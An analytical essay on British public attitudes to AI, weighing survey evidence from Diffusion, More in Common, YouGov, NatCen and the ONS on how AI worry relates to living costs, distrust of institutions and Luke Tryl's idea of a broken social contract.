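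People who use a technology heavily don't necessarily approve of it. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy, co-wrote the research behind King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. He concluded that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent." In YouGov's June poll, people who spent more than four hours a day on social media were much less likely than the lightest users to view social media companies unfavourably (36% against 67%), yet two-thirds of these heavy users wanted to cut down or stop.

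Diffusion argues, contrary to the Tony Blair Institute, that knowing about AI doesn't make people less worried and may make them more so. Its main evidence comes from dividing the public into six "mindsets". In three of them, more than 80% of people have used AI, but the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81%. But Diffusion used concern about AI to create the mindsets, so they were bound to differ on it. Weighted by group size, about 52% of people in those three mindsets are concerned, compared with 84% in the other three. Diffusion also found that 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. Its data therefore fit the Tony Blair Institute's correlation quite well, though they also show that many users remain worried.

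### Whether attitudes predict policy views better than demographics

The six mindsets come from Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a project with the Minderoo Foundation that combined a survey of 2,911 adults with five focus groups. They are based on how concerned and excited people are about AI, who they expect to win and lose from it, and whether they think change is too fast. They range from Market Optimists (16% of the public), who are excited and fairly relaxed about the pace of change, to Alarmed Populists (20%), almost all of whom are concerned. *UK AI Compass* claims that people's mindset predicts their policy views, voting and response to political messages more reliably than any single demographic characteristic.

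This is probably true of policy views, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and moving too fast will naturally want the government to control it, so Diffusion is to some extent predicting an opinion from a closely related one. "Any single demographic" is also an easy standard to beat, and a harder test would compare the mindsets with age, sex, education and region combined. On the broadest question there is little disagreement to predict, because 85% of the public want stronger laws to make AI safe.

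Voting is a better test because the mindsets aren't based on party preference, but the results are mixed. Diffusion found that 40% of Pragmatic Sceptics, who are educated, heavy users of AI and worried about it, intended to vote Green, and 40% of Disengaged Traditionalists intended to vote Reform. But two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists are over 55, so age may explain part of their support for Reform. Alarmed Populists were almost equally likely to choose the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%), so alarm about AI does little to predict which of those parties someone will choose.

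More in Common instead starts from general values and then looks at what each segment thinks of technology. The British Social Attitudes report by NatCen, a social research organisation, offers some support for that approach. It cites research suggesting that political ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does, although most such studies come from outside the UK. In the United States, for example, conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. If British opinion followed the same pattern, concern about AI would be a poor guide to support for regulation, and the Seven Segments might predict it better. Diffusion's results suggest that it doesn't, because even the Market Optimists overwhelmingly support stronger government powers.

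## How Tryl links these worries to living costs and institutions

Tryl treats AI as one more strain on a social contract that he thinks was already failing. In the Public Finance interview, he dated that contract to the Beveridge Report of 1942, the plan behind Britain's welfare state, and said the contract now "faces an existential test".

Tryl's account begins with the 2008 financial crisis. People in his focus groups describe the years since then as one thing after another, with a constant sense of going backwards. They can no longer afford ordinary activities, like taking the children on a day trip, or care for an elderly parent. They work hard, feel they get nothing for it, and no longer count on public services or on anyone looking after them in old age. A nurse told Tryl that people at the top and people on benefits both got looked after, "and I get nothing".

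### How many people think the contract is broken

More in Common measured this mood in two studies. *Shattered Britain*, published in July 2025, used a poll of 20,000 people. The second study, a report on respect, was published in May 2026 with University College London's Policy Lab, and Tryl co-wrote the foreword. The figures cited below from that report come from a poll of 2,009 adults in Great Britain, conducted from 25 February to 2 March 2026.

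| Finding | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The country is on the wrong track | About 70% | *Shattered Britain* |
| Little or no trust in politicians | 87% | *Shattered Britain* |
| Money is one of their top three worries | 43% | *Shattered Britain* |
| They have cut down on luxuries because of the cost of living | 45% | *Shattered Britain* |
| The cost of living crisis will never end | About 50% | *Shattered Britain* |
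| In Britain today, hard work does not pay | 51% | Respect report |
| The government respects people like them "a little" or "not at all" | 75% | Respect report |

The result on hard work tests Tryl's claim most directly, and it shows a divided country. Most Progressive Activists and most Dissenting Disruptors think hard work isn't rewarded, although they agree on little else. The Incrementalist Left and Established Liberals, who make up 30% of the population, tend to think it is.

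The 75% figure, which the report's summary gives as 73%, makes opinion look harsher than it was because it includes people who thought the government respected them a little. Only 44% chose "not at all". These answers are about Keir Starmer's government, and opinion may have changed since Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister in July 2026, because Burnham was the only Labour politician in the study with a positive score for respect. The belief that hard work doesn't pay probably depends less on who is prime minister.

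Voters with the same complaint are moving to different parties. *Drivers of populism in 2026* (2026), a More in Common briefing from before the May 2026 elections, described young graduates moving to the Greens because they had followed the rules and still couldn't buy a home or pay off their student debt. Voters moving to Reform UK said "you're a mug for playing by the rules". Among people struggling to make ends meet, Reform had 39% of the vote, and Labour and the Greens had 15% each. The briefing doesn't mention AI, so voters evidently had other reasons to conclude that following the rules no longer brings the rewards they expected.

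### Where AI enters the argument

Tryl mentions AI at two points, when he forecasts white-collar displacement and when he lists AI alongside ageing and lower migration as a reason to rethink the state.

The three pressures on that list plausibly fit together, though Tryl didn't explain how. Ageing raises the cost of pensions and care, while lower migration leaves fewer workers to pay for them and fewer staff to provide the care. AI could ease both problems by doing some of the work, or worsen them by shrinking the wages that the state taxes. Someone who fears the second outcome and already thinks the state doesn't reward hard work has little reason to expect help if AI takes their job. Tryl didn't draw this conclusion, nor did he say that AI makes life more expensive or that people blame it for their bills.

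The respect report mentions AI when it advises universities to show that a degree is still worth the fees now that AI "is displacing the graduate job market". Tryl hedged this claim in his interview, but the report states it as fact. It then quotes Wasif, a pharmaceutical manager in Manchester, who regretted going to university because he had £100,000 of debt and earned the same as colleagues without degrees. His complaint fits the broken contract very well, but the report made the connection to AI, which he did not mention.

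### Zero-sum thinking and the trouble with promising growth

In Tryl's view, zero-sum thinking (the belief that "if someone else is gaining, I'm losing out") is growing and makes it harder to discuss reform of the state. He wondered whether people on middle incomes would worry less about what others receive if they could get a GP appointment or knew that a child with special needs would get support. He believes people will only stop thinking this way when they see things getting better.

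The respect report has some evidence for this. When More in Common asked whom Labour respected, 58% said the rich, 50% asylum seekers and 47% big businesses, and people in focus groups resented paying tax for others who seemed to get a better deal. But people can think others get better treatment without thinking that those people's gain causes their own loss. Tryl himself gave a counterexample when he said that young people support the triple lock, which guarantees yearly rises in the state pension, at least as much as pensioners do, even though the young will pay for it.

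People can say that growth from AI hasn't helped them without thinking in zero-sum terms. Suppose ten households earn £30,000 each, and AI raises one household's income by £20,000. Total income grows by almost 7% and nobody loses anything, but nine households are no better off. Those nine would be right to say that growth didn't help them. They would be thinking in zero-sum terms if they believed that the tenth household's £20,000 had come out of their wages.

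Polls rarely separate the two beliefs. In the United States, Ipsos asked 1,533 respondents who will benefit from widespread use of AI at work (*Groundwork June 2026 Survey Topline AI Results*, 2026). 51% said only or mostly business owners and executives, 27% said owners and workers equally, 6% said mostly or only workers, and 14% said nobody. In a separate question, 67% thought AI would make the worker experience worse, by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure on workers. These answers would fit zero-sum thinking, but testing for it properly would require asking whether owners will gain *because* workers lose. British opinion looks similar, judging by the King's College London survey.

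Tryl thinks Starmer's government was right to pursue growth but should have talked to the public about "living standards", because people don't necessarily think that growth benefits them. He was talking about economic policy in general, but findings from his agency, More in Common, support applying his advice to AI. The agency found that using AI for economic growth was a less compelling message than using technology to improve services people use regularly. People also gave a lower priority to "world-leading AI", which they felt was getting too much attention from the government of the time, probably Starmer's.

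Promising economic growth from AI has two weaknesses. First, many people don't believe AI will be good for the economy. In September 2025, The Independent reported Tony Blair Institute polling in which 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Second, many people care more about how income is shared than about its total. In *Shattered Britain*, every segment except Traditional Conservatives would rather narrow the gap between rich and poor, even if this meant a smaller economy. Traditional Conservatives are also fairly warm to the idea that technology can help businesses and the economy grow, so the growth message may suit them better.

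Others have independently given similar advice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* argues, in a statement about the Tony Blair Institute's study, that people want to know what AI will do for their children's education, their jobs and "their pockets". More in Common's research suggests what those benefits might be. Rooted Patriots were the segment most likely to name "saving me money" as a possible benefit of new technology, and three in ten Britons thought the most useful changes would be full access to their NHS records and easier appointment booking.

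But "living standards" is a riskier promise than "growth", because people can check it against their own bank balance. If bills keep rising after ministers have said that AI will make families better off, that will confirm many voters' view that politicians make promises they can't keep. In the respect report, 31% said such promises made them feel disrespected.

### Being frank about trade-offs

Tryl gets frustrated when people say that the public won't engage with trade-offs. He blames politicians for being unwilling to "level with the public". His example is the cut to the winter fuel allowance, a payment that helps pensioners with heating bills. He said the decision "came out of nowhere" and that the government hadn't made the argument for it first.

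The respect report supports half of this. In early 2026, 57% of the public thought Starmer only told people what they wanted to hear instead of explaining the trade-offs behind difficult decisions. So people notice when politicians aren't frank. The report doesn't show whether they would accept the trade-offs once someone explained them, and polls often leave the trade-offs out. For instance, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that 47% would support a tax on AI and 20% would oppose it. Support might well have been lower if YouGov had told respondents that the tax could delay tools that shorten NHS waiting lists.

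For AI, Tryl's approach would require ministers to state such downsides before committing to a policy. Software might assess benefit claims faster and more cheaply, for example, but it would also make mistakes, and some claimants would wrongly lose money. According to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, concern about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. A frank minister would say how many errors to expect, how claimants could appeal and who would answer for the failures. This last point seems to matter a lot. When More in Common asked how politicians could show that they can address the country's problems, the most popular answer (42%) was taking responsibility when things go wrong.

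Tryl also said that reform has to be "positioned as an opportunity", which is slightly at odds with being frank. AI may not be an opportunity for a graduate who can't find a first job, and calling it one could sound like the evasion he criticises.

Involving people early may do little good if they can't change anything. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use as popularity starts* (2026), 70% said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. *Shattered Britain* found that more than a third of adults think citizens' actions or choices have little or no influence on how society functions. The government would confirm that view if it consulted them and then carried on as planned.

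A British government can decide whether the NHS and the benefits system use more powerful AI models, whether employers must consult staff, and who pays for retraining, but not whether companies in America and China build those models. Public consultation could change the government's decisions, provided that ministers say at the start which ones are still open. Tryl doesn't make this distinction himself, but it fits his question about how to soften AI's harmful effects.

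Local government may be the best place to try giving people a say over AI. Tryl finds that people trust their neighbours and often think well of regional mayors, and he has praised community energy projects as a way to test new kinds of public service. A council could trial AI in one service and let residents vote on whether to keep it. That would give them real power over the service, though it wouldn't do much for the graduate job market.

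### Whether people connect AI with living costs themselves

AI is not among the main problems people think the country faces. In June 2026, the ONS asked adults which issues facing the UK were important, and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Issue | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Cost of living | 88% |
| NHS | 78% |
| Economy | 70% |
| Crime | 61% |
| Immigration | 59% |
| Employment | 54% |
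| Climate change and the environment | 53% |
| Housing | 52% |

The ONS asked about AI in separate questions, and its bulletin doesn't make clear whether this list included AI as an option. If it didn't, we can't infer from AI's absence how much people care about it. Deloitte's *State of the State 2026* (2026), which polled 5,847 UK adults, found a similar order of priorities for government, with the cost of living first at 74% and AI outside the top five. In an American survey that did include AI as an option, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. AI could plausibly be a low but rising priority in Britain too.

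Still, people who worry about AI may choose a different issue. Someone who fears that AI will take their job could tick "employment", or "cost of living" if they worry most about paying the mortgage.

In ONS data, concern about the cost of living hardly changed between June 2024 (87%) and June 2026 (88%), while the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. Growing worry about living costs therefore can't easily explain growing worry about AI, although a figure near 90% has little room to rise. Concern about employment rose alongside worry about AI, from 31% to 54%. The Work Foundation said AI "appears to be compounding" fears about the job market, but it also pointed to a slowing labour market and found that 12% of employers had made redundancies in the past year. Either could have raised concern about employment independently of AI.

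Some evidence suggests that people link AI to their own finances. About a third of adults under 50 told the ONS that AI could reduce their income, compared with 20% of those aged 50 to 69 and 6% of those aged 70 and over. They chose from a list of possible harms, so the ONS had suggested the idea to them. The question also covers only income, not what people pay for food or energy.

People connect AI with unfairness more readily than with prices. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said in Diffusion's *UK Compass*, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." When YouGov let people discuss AI in their own words, fairness and inequality were among the most emotive subjects, and many cautiously hoped that AI would make society more equal. NatCen found that people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds were more likely to feel that AI reinforces existing inequalities. These concerns about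 fairness are close to Tryl's idea of the social contract. The narrower link between AI and the cost of living comes mostly from analysts. More in Common's newer report on AI, *Sorry, I didn't quite get that*, may contain more direct evidence.

### Separating general distrust from fear of AI

A person who distrusts everyone in power will probably distrust whoever is in charge of AI as well. A poll showing that distrustful people worry about AI can't reveal whether AI itself bothers them. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI, their trust in institutions, their finances and their work, and then fit a model such as

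$$W = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma M + \delta E + \varepsilon$$

Here $W$ is a person's worry about AI, $D$ is their general distrust, $M$ is their financial strain, $E$ is how exposed their job is to AI, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. If $\beta$ is large and $\delta$ is close to zero, worry about AI is mostly general distrust. If $\delta$ is large, people in exposed jobs worry more than equally distrustful people in safer ones, which would suggest a specific fear. A large $\gamma$ would support a link with living costs. The researchers should use people's actual trust scores instead of the Seven Segments, because each segment combines trust with many other attitudes.

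A survey could also ask about another new thing from the same institutions, such as new electricity pylons. If distrustful people are as worried about pylons as about AI, their worry is probably not about AI itself. An experiment could describe the same AI system to everyone, but tell half of them that the NHS runs it and the other half that a technology company does. A big difference between the two groups' answers would point to distrust of the company.

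The change of prime minister offers another test of whether general distrust of politicians explains worry about AI. More in Common called its newsletter of 31 July 2026 "Inside the Burnham Bounce", which suggests that opinion of the government improved, at least for a while. A pollster who interviewed the same people before and after July could check whether those who gained trust in the government also became less worried about AI. If they stayed just as worried, distrust would be a poor explanation.
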